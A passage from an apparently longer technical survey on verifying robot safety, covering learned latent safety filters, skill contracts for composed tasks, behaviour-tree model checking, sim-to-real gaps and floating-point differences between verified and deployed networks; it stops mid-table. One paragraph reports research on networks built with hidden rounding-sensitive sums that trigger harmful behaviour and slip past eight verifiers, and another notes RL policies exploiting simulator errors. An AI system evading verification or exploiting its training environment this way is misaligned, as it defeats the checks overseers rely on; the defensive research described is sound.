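A distance formula can't express "the coffee is about to spill". A latent safety filter tries to learn such a hazard from images. An encoder network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state z. A second network f predicts the next latent state after an action a, and a third gives each state a safety margin l(z), which is negative for images that people labelled as failures. Training then looks for a value function that satisfies

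V(z) = min( l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) ).

The value V is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a cup is still upright, with a margin of 0.3, but is sliding towards the edge of a tray so fast that the margin will fall to −0.2 even if the robot takes the best actions. Then V is −0.2, and it is too late for the filter to prevent the failure.

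The calculation is a form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but every part of it is learned. The encoder may discard the faint shine of liquid on a floor, the prediction network's training data may not include a lid coming loose, and the margin depends on a limited set of labels. Even a formal proof that V solves the equation would apply only to the learned model, because there is no independent equation for the coffee against which to check that model.

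Some information never reaches the encoder. For example, a full steel cup and an empty one can produce identical images from the side, so the filter has to treat them identically. A longer history of images or a wrist force sensor could distinguish them, but better training on single images could not. Wan and colleagues class latent safety filters as verifiers whose scores describe the model itself and relate only indirectly to the task.

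These filters are still worth testing because many hazards have no geometric rule to use instead. Any evidence for them is statistical, and only runs in which a spill was about to happen can be used to bound the miss rate.

### Carrying a full cup past a person

Suppose a mobile robot carries an open cup of hot coffee past someone in a kitchen. Its requirements need different kinds of evidence:

| Requirement | Best available evidence | Main condition |
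|---|---|---|
| Arm and base avoid walls and furniture | geometric proof | complete map, bounded tracking error |
| Robot stops before it can hit the person | geometric proof | bounded measurement error and human speed |
| Hand keeps the cup within 5° of upright | geometric proof | the cup doesn't move in the hand |
| Cup doesn't slip | statistical test | same range of cups, loads and wetness |
| Camera detects the person and a full cup | statistical test | same people, lighting and cups |
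| Coffee stays in the cup | statistical test, partly physics | known fill level and acceleration |
| Robot passes at an acceptable distance | no accepted specification | |
| Risk of scalding is acceptable | no accepted specification | |

The geometric proofs are the strongest, but each depends on statistical evidence from the rows below it. A proof that the hand stays level is of little use if the cup rotates between the fingers, and a proof about the person's reachable set holds only if the camera has found the person.

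Proving each requirement separately can also hide a conflict between them. Suppose the arm carries a cup with an inner radius of 4 cm, filled with coffee to 1 cm below the rim. A steady acceleration a raises the liquid at the wall by 4 cm × a/g, where g is 9.81 m/s², so the coffee spills at about 2.5 m/s². If the acceleration changes suddenly, the liquid can swing roughly twice as high, which lowers the limit to about 1.2 m/s². In Thumm and Althoff's shield, the joint that brakes at 10 rad/s² slows a robot hand 0.7 m from it at 7 m/s². Stopping the arm to protect a person could therefore throw hot coffee at them.

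A gentler verified stop avoids this, but needs more space. These figures assume that the person may move at 1.6 m/s and leave out delays and measurement error:

| Speed of the cup | Braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 7 m/s² | 0.13 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 1.2 m/s² | 0.28 m |

The robot can keep 0.77 m away in a wide kitchen, but in a narrow one it has to slow to 0.2 m/s or wait. The team can calculate the braking limit from simple physics, but still has to test it with real cups because the calculation leaves out vibration and the arm's repeated small corrections.

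Thumm and Althoff's condition counts a contact as safe if the person walks into a stationary arm, but if the arm is holding an open cup of hot coffee, the contact can still cause a burn. The energy limits don't close this gap in the specification because they cover impact, not heat. A lid would make much of the problem geometric again, but without one, someone has to decide whether the robot should lower the cup, turn it away, warn the person or refuse to carry the drink.

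## Combining verified skills into a complete task

A robot that fetches a cup runs several skills in sequence. A proof or test result for one skill applies only if that skill starts in a situation the proof or test covered, and the previous skill determines the starting situation.

### How a task calls its skills

A planner, a state machine or a behaviour tree usually selects which skill runs next. A planner works out the order of skills from a goal. A state machine lists the stages of the task and every permitted transition between them, so the number of transitions can grow with the square of the number of stages.

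A behaviour tree avoids that list. As Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, explain, a program re-evaluates the tree from its root at every "tick", and each node returns success, failure or running. A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails, while a selector node tries them in order until one succeeds. Either node also stops at a child that is still running. For the cup, a selector could have two branches:

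- a sequence of "battery low?" and "drive to the charger"
- a sequence of "drive to the counter", "grasp the cup" and "drive to the table"

While the battery is fine, the check in the upper branch fails and the selector moves on to the fetch sequence.

The tree only fixes the order. A skill contract adds the conditions under which each skill works: its admissible start states, its guaranteed end states, a time limit and a minimum success probability. Here are invented contracts for the fetch task:

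| Skill | Start states | End states | Time limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to counter | anywhere on the map, arm folded | within 10 cm and 10° of the grasping position, at rest | 60 s | 0.983 |
| Grasp cup | within 15 cm and 15° of the grasping position, arm folded, cup upright | cup in hand, arm folded | 20 s | 0.983 |
| Drive to table | cup in hand, arm folded | within 10 cm of the table position, at rest | 60 s | 0.983 |

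### When navigation stops at the wrong angle

If the drive to the counter instead counted as finished at any heading within 30° of the grasping position, and the final headings were evenly spread, half the grasps would start from an untested angle. The cup might hide its handle from the camera, or the counter might block the elbow, and the grasp would fail even though navigation had met its own requirement.

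Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured how often such problems occur. Their robot policy succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks in simulation but in only 19 of 100 runs of tasks that combined 2 to 15 subtasks. This drop could occur without any handover problems, because if each skill succeeds 80% of the time and failures are independent, a task succeeds 64% of the time with two skills and 3.5% with fifteen. The review of the 81 failed runs is better evidence of handover problems, because it attributes 25.9% of the failures to navigation and base positioning. In many of these runs, the robot reached the right area but stopped where the arm couldn't do the task.

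The team added a check before each handover that estimates the distance to the target and moves the base if necessary. This check and three other changes raised the number of successful runs on a physical robot from 5 to 13 out of 20. The check does not account for joint limits or collisions, so it covers only part of a start condition.

Chai, Lee and Lim (2025) point out in *N2M* that a learned grasping policy can fail on an object within reach because the view from the robot's position lies outside the policy's training data. They ran the policy from many positions and trained a network on the successful ones to predict good starting points. In one simulated task, 20 such runs were enough for the predicted positions to outperform the fixed position used to collect the policy's training data. The predictions help the robot choose where to stop but don't guarantee a minimum success probability,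 so a contract still needs separate tests.

The arm's position at the end of one skill can also make the next one fail. *MobiAgent* (2026) describes a run in which a robot picked up a can but ended with its arm raised and turned away from the bin, and the placing skill could not recover. The paper suggests inserting a skill that resets the arm, or varying the start states during training. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) resets the arm after every skill and lets the manipulation skills move the base, so that they can start from wherever navigation might stop.

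### Dividing a requirement among the skills

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, turned such contracts into a method for training and checking whole tasks. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, extended it to robots that can't observe their full state. The method works as follows:

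1. Engineers define start states, end states and a time limit for each skill. The end states of one skill must lie entirely within the start states of another or not overlap them at all.
2. A program builds a parametric Markov decision process. Its states are groups of situations in which the same skills can start, and its actions are the skills. Skill c leads to its end states with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The values p_c are parameters because nobody knows them yet.
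3. An optimiser finds the route and the smallest values of p_c (by their sum) that meet the requirement for the whole task. These values become the targets for the skills.
4. The program trains the skill that is furthest below its target, then runs it repeatedly to estimate its success rate.
5. The optimiser computes new targets from the estimates. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its target can't exceed its estimated success rate. The cycle ends when the predicted task success is high enough or no set of targets can meet the requirement.

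The fetch task has only one route, so its predicted success probability is the product of those of its three skills, two drives and a grasp. If each skill succeeds with probability 0.98, the task succeeds with probability 0.98³ ≈ 0.941, which is below a requirement of 0.95. The three targets that meet the requirement with the smallest sum are equal, at 0.95^(1/3) ≈ 0.983 each. If the grasp cannot exceed 0.97, the two drives need √(0.95/0.97) ≈ 0.990 each. If it cannot exceed 0.94, even perfect driving isn't enough, and the team needs another route, a way to recover from failed grasps or a lower requirement.

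By the zero-failure formula used for test campaigns, about 175 trials without a failure support a success probability of at least 0.983 for one skill at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all three skills' figures at once, the 5% error chance must be split equally among them, so each skill needs about 240 trials without a failure.

If the team only needs to show that this one task succeeds with probability at least 0.95, far fewer trials are enough. If the true product of the three probabilities were below 0.95, the chance that all n trials of every skill would succeed would be less than 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 59. Under the same independence assumption, 59 successful runs of the complete task, with no failures, support the same claim. The extra trials for separate contracts are worthwhile when the team reuses the skills in other tasks.

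Neary and colleagues prove that if each skill succeeds with probability at least p_c from each of its start states, the whole task succeeds at least as often as the model predicts. The proof takes the skills in order. Whatever happened earlier, the robot begins the next skill in one of that skill's start states, so the skill succeeds with probability at least p_c. Each skill therefore multiplies the probability of success so far by at least p_c.

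This argument doesn't assume that failures are independent, but it requires p_c to hold for the worst start state, not just on average. In the experiments, the team estimated p_c from randomly drawn start states, which measures the average. They acknowledge that this gives only a rough estimate of the minimum.

### Predicted and observed success in the labyrinths

The main experiments take place in simulated labyrinths, where each skill crosses one room and touching lava ends the task. The requirement is to reach the goal with probability 0.95. In the grid version, built in MiniGrid, every action has a 10% chance of having a different action's effect. The team ran each skill 300 times after each round of training.

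The shortest route used four skills and passed through rooms with lava. The skill for one of those rooms had a target success probability of 0.97 but reached only 0.88 after 500,000 training steps. The optimiser lowered that skill's target to 0.88 and switched to a longer route that used five other skills, each with a target of 0.99. Those skills met their targets, and the predicted probability of completing the task rose above 0.95. Skills that neither route needed were not trained.

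| Version | Robot's observation | Result for the skill in the lava room | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (MiniGrid) | position and heading | 0.88 | longer route meets 0.95 |
| Grid with images (MiniGrid) | 140 × 140 pixel view of its surroundings | 0.94, predicted task success 0.91 | switch to the longer route |
| Rolling ball (Unity) | position, speed and target position | too low for the short route | longer route meets 0.95 |

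In the grid version, the team also measured the whole task's success rate at regular points during training, and it closely matched the prediction. This supports the model for that labyrinth, but it isn't a strong test of the theorem. If the p_c values were true minimums, the observed rate would normally be higher than predicted, so the close match probably reflects the use of averages. Even 300 runs without a failure are barely enough to support a target of 0.99 for a single skill at 95% confidence.

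A single policy trained on the whole grid task needed about 30 million steps, while the separate skills needed fewer than 2 million. In the rolling-ball version, the single policy had not met the requirement after 13 million steps, but the separate skills met it after 450,000. Neary and colleagues note that this isn't a fair comparison, because only their method received the start and end states of each room.

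The researchers then arranged six rooms into four labyrinths and reused the skills. The model predicted, without any training or test runs in the fourth labyrinth, that existing skills would meet the requirement there. This works in a simulator because a copied room behaves exactly like the original. Two real kitchens of the same design may still differ in lighting, flooring and clutter.

### A wheeled robot outdoors

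Neary, Ellis and colleagues applied the method to a physical Warthog, a four-wheeled ground robot that had to drive around a building, in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They trained the skills in a simple Unity simulation, then ran them in a second simulator with the robot's full software before moving them to the hardware. A skill could start within 3.0 m of a set position and 0.5 radians of a set heading, and ended within 1.0 m and 0.4 radians of the next position and heading.

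After 100 simulated runs each, the six skills for one side of the building had estimated success rates of 1.00, 0.98, 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 and 0.97. The weakest skill had a target of 0.95, and the other targets equalled the estimates. If the route uses all six skills, the targets multiply to 0.903, below the 0.95 required for the whole task. More training raised the weakest skill's estimate to 1.00 and the product of the six estimates to 0.951. With 100 runs per skill, sampling error alone means that the true product could be as low as about 0.90.

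Four runs on the robot followed almost the same path as five runs in the full-software simulator. This is good evidence that the simulator predicts the robot's path on this route, but four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

The team then blocked the path with a barricade. One skill's estimate dropped to zero, and the optimiser chose a route on the other side of the building. The new route worked in all five simulated runs but failed on the physical robot because one skill never reached its required final heading. Loose gravel was probably the cause. The team changed that skill's start and end headings to allow gentler turns, then retrained it and both its neighbours, whose contracts had changed as a result. The other skills needed no retraining. The paper reports that the robot then completed the task consistently on the new route.

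### What a probabilistic model checker adds

In this task model, any failure ends the task, but a probabilistic model checker can also handle models with retries and other loops. It calculates each state's chance of success from those of the states that can follow it, and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

Suppose a grasp succeeds 94% of the time, fails but leaves the cup standing 5% of the time, and knocks it over 1% of the time, while each of the two drives succeeds with probability 0.983. Without a retry, the task succeeds with probability 0.908. Allowing one retry when the cup is still standing raises the grasp's success probability to 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.94 = 0.987 and the task's to 0.954. Unlimited retries would raise the task's success probability only to 0.956.

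If retries use up the battery, engineers add the charge level to the state and count a retry as a failure if it leaves too little charge to reach the table. They can also split the failure state into "stopped safely" and "caused harm". Otherwise, a robot that hits someone in 5% of runs could still meet a required success probability of 0.95.

The task may also depend on events whose probability is unknown. Suppose a person may push the cup towards the wall after a failed grasp, which lowers the success rate of the retry to 0.70. The checker assumes the worst case, which here gives a task success probability of 0.942, below the requirement. An average over observed behaviour could hide this shortfall if people rarely touched the cup during the tests.

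### Checking the tree and the software around it

Some faults lie in the behaviour tree itself and don't depend on probabilities. BehaVerify translates a behaviour tree and a model of its surroundings into the language of the model checker nuXmv, which confirms an LTL requirement or returns a counterexample. The translation treats a complete tick as one step to keep the model small.

Serbinowska and colleagues tested trees that contain neural networks on a simulated drone in a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles. They trained two networks, one with 100% accuracy on its training data and one with 99.95%. Each network takes four whole numbers as input, so the tool could run it on all 10,000 combinations and store the outputs in a table. The checker proved that neither network steers the drone into an obstacle, but only the network with 100% training accuracy always reached its goal. The other sometimes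 output "don't move", which left the drone's position and the goal unchanged, so it gave the same output at every later tick.

The tool also found a fault in a drone tree that the team had rebuilt from another group's published example. When the battery became critical, the tree went back to a skill that was already running and skipped the battery check, so the drone didn't land. The original study had not checked this requirement. The two groups' tools treat some nodes differently, so the fault still needs to be confirmed in the original tree.

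The *AS2FM* tool (Henkel, Lampacrescia and colleagues, 2025) combines the robot's behaviour tree with models of its skills, its environment and the messages in ROS 2, a widely used robot software framework. A statistical model checker then simulates runs until it can estimate the probability that the system satisfies a given property to a chosen precision.

In their example, an assembly robot has to start a recovery if a block falls from its gripper, which happens in half of the modelled runs. The estimated probability of correct behaviour was only 0.499 because the behaviour tree checked for a fallen block only before the movement began. Replacing the Sequence node with a ReactiveSequence, which repeats the check during the movement, raised the estimate to 1. At the tool's settings (95% confidence and an error of up to 0.01), the analysis could still miss a fault that occurs in one run out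 of 200.

Simulation scales better than exhaustive checking. On a grid-world task, the runtime of Henkel and colleagues' simulation-based tool grew linearly with grid size, while BehaVerify's grew exponentially. However, BehaVerify was faster on grids up to size 110, and because it checks exhaustively, its results hold for every run of the model.

Both tools depend on the deployed software treating the tree exactly as the model does. Serbinowska and colleagues note that a plain sequence in PyTrees, the library their tool uses, corresponds to a ReactiveSequence in BehaviorTree.CPP. If a team verified the assembly tree using the PyTrees meaning of a sequence and ran it unchanged in BehaviorTree.CPP, the dropped-block fault could return. *PROSKILL* (2024), which describes a language for verifying and executing skills, suggests simplifying only the model used for offline verification and keeping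 the run-time model complete, so that the robot executes what the programmer intended.

### Dependent failures and changed start states

Dependence between failures can raise the failure rate of a simple sequence only slightly above what it would be if they were independent. If each of three skills fails in at most 2% of actual task runs, the task fails in at most 6%, however the failures are related. This limit falls to 5.9% if the failures are independent and to 2% if one bad map causes all of them. To guarantee a task success rate of 0.95, each skill needs a success rate of 0.9833 without assuming independence, or 0.9830 with it.

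The benefit of a retry depends much more on whether the attempts are independent. In the fetch example, one retry raised the task's success probability from 0.908 to 0.954 because the second grasp had an independent 94% chance of success. If a miscalibrated camera caused the first miss, it will probably cause a second, and the task's success probability will stay near 0.908.

The greater danger is that a skill fails more often within the task than in its own tests. This can happen when an earlier skill succeeds but leaves the next one in a difficult start state. *GeoHAT* (2026) reports that poor grasps shifted objects slightly in the hand and later made the placement fail. Suppose a grasping skill always works from 98.5% of its start states and never from the rest. Tests from random start states would show a 98.5% success rate, above the target. But if navigation ends in one of the bad states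 in three runs out of ten, the grasp succeeds only 70% of the time and the whole task about 68%.

Tests can easily miss this, as the Warthog's contracts show. Positions within 1.0 m make up a ninth of the area within 3.0 m, and headings within 0.4 radians make up four fifths of those within 0.5. If the tests covered the start states evenly, only about 9 of the 100 runs per skill began where the previous skill could end. Nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% from those states.

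Localisation errors can affect several contracts at once. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ends a skill as soon as the robot reaches an end state, but a real robot can only estimate its position. If the map is shifted by 10 cm, a robot that appears to be 10 cm from the grasping position may be 20 cm away, beyond the contract's 15 cm limit. If all 720 trials of the three skills used the same accurate map, they provide no evidence about this error.

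A shield can also change where a skill ends. If the grasping position is 25 cm from the counter and the shield keeps the base 30 cm away, a contract that allows only 3 cm of error can never be met, and the drive always times out. An arm shield may stop the hand halfway when a person comes close. If the tree treats the stopped motion as complete, the robot drives off with its arm extended. The tree should therefore check the start conditions of the next skill, even when the previous one reports success.

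Teams should measure success rates with the shield on, because a shield can lower them, as FEARL's did. They can also start trials from the states in which the previous skill stopped. This makes the tests more realistic but also makes each result depend on the earlier skill, so the team has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains that skill or changes its shield.

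## Where verified models and real robots come apart

Every guarantee so far, including the contracts between skills, holds only if the robot behaves like the model. A robot can therefore collide even though the proof is correct. Take the policy that approaches a wall at v = 0.5(d − 0.3). In the model, the lidar reading equals the true distance d, and the robot never gets closer than 0.3 m. Suppose the wall is glass, and the lidar gets no echo and reports its maximum range of 5 m. The policy then sets a speed of 2.35 m/s and drives the robot into the glass.

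An assumption in a safety proof can hold in the proof's model but fail in a physics simulator, which adds effects such as wheel slip or slow brakes. It can also hold in the simulator but fail on the robot. A simulator would reveal the slow brakes but might well miss a lidar's failure to detect glass, since simulated lidars often compute distances with the same geometry as the proof.

### A proof about a racing car

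Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified an RL-trained skill in closed loop and then ran it on a physical robot. The robot, a one-tenth-scale racing car called an F1/10, had to drive through hallways with right-angled turns at constant throttle. Ten times a second, the network received lidar readings and returned a steering angle between −15° and 15°.

The team modelled the motion with a bicycle model, which merges the left and right wheels into one front and one rear wheel. For position (x, y), heading θ, speed v and steering angle δ, their measured constants give

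dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = (v / 0.45) × tan δ, dv/dt = 1.633 × (2.4 − v).

The car's speed approaches 2.4 m/s. At full steering, the car follows a circle with a radius of about 1.7 m, so a 90° turn takes 1.1 s, or 11 decisions. The full model also includes a slip angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The team set this angle to zero because most verification tools can't handle the arctangent in its formula. The formula gives a slip angle of 7.6° at full steering, but the team saw no significant loss of accuracy from omitting it.

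The lidar model uses only geometry. A ray's reading is the shortest distance to the wall it hits, divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the wall's perpendicular. For a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80° reads 4.32 m and a ray at 81° reads 4.79 m. A one-degree uncertainty in the car's heading can therefore make a reading uncertain by almost half a metre. In a turn, a ray may hit any of four walls. If the car's position is too uncertain to determine which one, the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

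The team trained the networks with two RL algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Both learn a Q function, and TD3 uses two Q networks to make training more stable. The agent received 10 points for each step without a crash, minus a penalty for sharp steering outside the turns, and lost 100 points for a crash. The team added the steering penalty to produce smooth policies, which are easier to verify.

The car was required to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, starting anywhere in a 20 cm-wide range in the middle of the hallway. Seven seconds is long enough to take one turn and reach roughly the middle of the next hallway. The verifier Verisig split the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide, or smaller if the proof failed.

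With 21 lidar rays, Verisig proved the requirement for 7 of 12 networks. With 41 rays, it nearly succeeded for one network, but 2 of the 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours. It failed for both networks with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 rays of the car's lidar.

In the successful cases, the network took up only 5% to 12% of the verification time. Most of the rest went to the car's motion and especially the lidar model, so even a much faster network verifier would have sped up these proofs only slightly. With 41 rays, the average piece took 3.3 hours, so 100 pieces took about two weeks of processor time.

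### The same networks in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They tested all 12 networks with 21 rays, including the five without a proof, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the unmodified hallway. Each network had ten runs of 7 s in each setting. The table groups the runs that ended without hitting a wall:

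| Networks | Surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |

Lidar faults caused the crashes. When a shiny surface deflects a ray, the lidar receives no echo and the car registers open space in that direction. In a turn, long readings on one side normally show where the next hallway begins, so a missing echo can look like an opening in the wall. A few such faults occurred even with the shiny surfaces covered.

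In the covered hallway, the networks with a safety proof avoided the walls in 91% of runs and the networks without one in 90%, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour. In most cases without a proof, Verisig had run out of time. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that the model predicts the car's behaviour well while the lidar works. It tested even this only roughly, because the team counted a run as safe if the car didn't touch a wall, while the theorem guaranteed 0.3 m of clearance.

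In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm affected the results far more than whether a network had been verified. The two verified DDPG networks crashed into a wall in 18 of 20 runs. Verifying them had required pieces of 0.2 cm instead of 0.5 cm, which the team interprets as a sign of sensitivity to small input changes. But this sign isn't reliable, because two other DDPG networks each completed 8 of 10 runs even though Verisig couldn't verify them with pieces as small as 0.1 cm.

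The team could reproduce the failures once they knew what to simulate. They removed five of the 21 rays at random around the turn and ran four of the networks again:

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
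| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

They then tried to train networks that could cope with missing rays, but neither algorithm produced a robust one. The obvious remedy of adding the fault to the training simulator therefore didn't work here. Adding it to the proof would also have been difficult. If any five of 21 rays may be missing, there are 20,349 combinations at every decision. (Later researchers learned a noise model for this lidar from data instead.)

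The training simulator ran the same equations as the proof. Those equations did not include the reflections, so no number of simulated runs could have revealed them.

### Physical, sensing and execution causes

Reflections are one of many reasons a robot behaves differently from its model. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, sort these causes into three layers: physical (vehicle and surroundings), cyber (sensing and estimation) and execution (computing and timing). They report no experiments of their own, but other studies have measured examples.

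**Friction** belongs to the physical layer. The F1/10 car's bicycle model assumes that the tyres never slide. At 2.4 m/s and full steering, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.35. A dry floor usually provides that. If the floor is too slippery, the real car runs wide of the curve the model predicts. At 5 m/s, the same curve would need a coefficient of about 1.5, more than ordinary tyres provide.

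Tyre slip can also make a robot's estimate of its position less accurate. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) describes a small-scale racing car that estimates its movement partly from its motor speed and steering, then passes the result to the localisation software. When the wheels spin, this estimate is wrong. *Robustness Evaluation of Localization Techniques for Autonomous Racing* (2024) measured the effect by taping a car's tyres to make them slippery. With untaped tyres, the car's average sideways error was 6.9 cm using the localisation program Cartographer and 8.2 cm using SynPF, which tracks many candidate positions at once. With taped tyres, the error rose to 11.4 cm using Cartographer but was 7.7 cm using SynPF.

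Localisation errors, like reflections, belong to the sensing layer. In *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (2024), a predictive planner completed simulated laps at every friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.0 when given the car's exact position. With an estimated position, it succeeded only up to 0.6. It probably failed at higher friction because it drove faster when the tyres had more grip, which left less room for error.

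*er.autopilot 1.0* (2023) reports that a full-size racing car's localisation error along the track averaged about 30 cm, with peaks near 2 m only above 70 m/s. The team had no independent reference for the car's true position, so these figures are estimates. At 70 m/s, a car covers 2 m in 29 milliseconds, so a timing error that small could produce a position error as large as the peaks.

**Delay** belongs to the execution layer. The F1/10 model has no delay between a lidar scan and the steering command based on it. If a command arrives one decision late, the car travels another 24 cm on the old command, which is most of its 30 cm clearance. Average delay can hide this problem. Suppose the computer normally takes 50 ms but takes 200 ms once in 1,000 decisions. The average is only 50.15 ms, yet about 7% of 7-second runs contain at least one slow decision. Maghsoumi and Fallah therefore recommend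 reporting the whole distribution of delays, including the slowest 1%.

Safety software can itself cause such delays. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, Abuelsamen (2026) reports that a term that keeps the two arms of the Bunny-VisionPro system from hitting each other raised its motion-control time from 0.74 to 7.85 ms. That would be too slow for Thumm and Althoff's human-protection shield, which checks the arm every 4 ms. The ARCH pendulum benchmark has already shown that timing alone can change the outcome in a model, but there is less evidence on how often delays cause failures on physical robots.

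Errors from different layers can also add up, which testing each component separately would miss. A robot 30 cm from a wall can tolerate an 11 cm position error toward the wall or a late command that carries it 24 cm closer, but not both.

The boundaries between the layers are partly a matter of choice. For force-based grasping, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) instead lists perception, actuators, contact physics and unfamiliar states, and counts response delays as an actuator problem. The racing taxonomy is more useful for assigning work, because a better tyre model won't fix a scheduling problem.

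### When the better simulated policy is worse on the robot

Maghsoumi and Fallah use the term "performance flip" for cases where the policy that ranks highest in simulation does worse than others on the robot. Such flips make a simulator less reliable for choosing between policies, whereas a uniform drop on hardware, such as 10 percentage points for every policy, would leave the ranking unchanged.

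*Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) compared navigation policies in the Habitat simulator and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. When policies were ranked by a score that combines success and path length, nine pairs had the opposite order on the real robot. One reason was that Habitat let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, while the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. After a few changes to the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84 and the number of reversed pairs fell to five, about 14% of all pairs.

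*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) found that four policies ranked in the opposite order in real homes from their order in simulation. The policy that scored worst in simulation and best in reality had learned only by imitation, whereas the others had additional RL training in the simulator. RL optimises whatever the simulator rewards, including behaviour that exploits its errors, so more training can make transfer worse.

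Recent manipulation studies are more encouraging. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real results for picking up objects, based on 752 real-world tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because they relied on fewer real runs. *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt real scenes in simulation and found that three policies ranked in the same order as on the robot in both tasks it tested. This is modest evidence, because a random ranking of three policies would be correct one time in six.

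Ranking policies correctly in simulation helps a team choose one, but it isn't enough to justify a safety limit. The simulator in *DREAM* erred on the cautious side, with success rates mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones. Another simulator could rank every policy correctly and still show half the real number of collisions. All four studies also compare policies by how well they complete tasks rather than how often they break a safety rule.

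### Differences between the verified network and the deployed program

A robot's behaviour can also differ from what was proved because its computer doesn't calculate exactly the function the verifier analysed. Verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation.

The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same sum gives 1. Changing the order to 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, so the order may depend on the chip, the software library or how many inputs the program processes at once.

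In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that correct bounds on the formula's output (theoretical soundness) aren't necessarily correct for the output of the program that runs (practical soundness). They also built networks with a hidden sum, like the one above, that triggers harmful behaviour when its result changes. One of these networks recognised 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another recognised 0.11% when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten.

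The team tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a close relative of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Each one missed the harmful behaviour in at least two of the networks. The most difficult network never misbehaved in any of the eight computing environments tested, so the failure that the verifiers missed there was possible but not observed. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used rounding errors to find wrong results from two verifiers.

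These attacks matter if a team downloads a network from a source it doesn't trust, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. For a normal policy, rounding matters mainly when two actions have almost the same score. If a neuron has 16 inputs and the absolute values of its weighted inputs add up to at most 160, a standard bound limits the 32-bit rounding error to about 16 × 160 × 6×10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.00015, whatever the order of the sum. Later layers can increase this error, but engineers can bound the increase too.

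If each action score can be wrong by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that a safe action always beats "forward" by more than 0.002. The slack in the TurtleBot study had the opposite effect because it allowed "forward" to win by a small margin. Requiring a safety margin fails for the sabotaged networks only because their error bounds are huge. With weights of 2²⁴, the bound for a three-term sum is about 6, which an engineer would notice.

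Quantisation causes larger differences. To save time and memory, engineers often replace a network's weights with 8-bit integers. If the weights lie between −2 and 2, the 256 available values are about 0.016 apart, so rounding can change each weight by up to 0.008. In a neuron with 16 inputs of size 1, these changes can add up to 0.125. A proof about the original network gives little assurance about the rounded one, so the team should verify the version it installs. Quantisation can also make a proof more reliable. Szász and colleagues point out that fixed-point arithmetic, which uses evenly spaced numbers, has a bounded rounding error and could allow practically sound verification.

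Preprocessing can introduce errors larger than either of these. Suppose a program selects 21 of the F1/10 car's 1,081 rays but starts counting at 1 instead of 0. Every ray is then off by 0.25°, and with the wall 0.75 m away, the reading at 80° changes by 11 cm. FEARL's lidar averaging has a similar effect, though it was intentional. Feeding recorded sensor data to both the installed program and the verified network and comparing their actions won't reveal every difference, but it should catch wrong units, swapped inputs and shifted rays.

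### How simulators approximate contact

Contact is a major source of simulator error in manipulation. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) compared several physics engines with motion-capture recordings of a real arm and found that simulating the arm's own movement was largely solved, but simulating contact between objects was not. The strongest proofs for arms also cover the arm's movement but not contact.

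Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, explain where the errors come from. Rigid contact follows three laws. Surfaces can push but not pull, and only when they touch. Friction is at most μ times the force pressing them together. When surfaces slide, friction acts directly against the motion. Solving all three together is slow and may fail, so most simulators relax at least one of them:

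| Simulators | Approximation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
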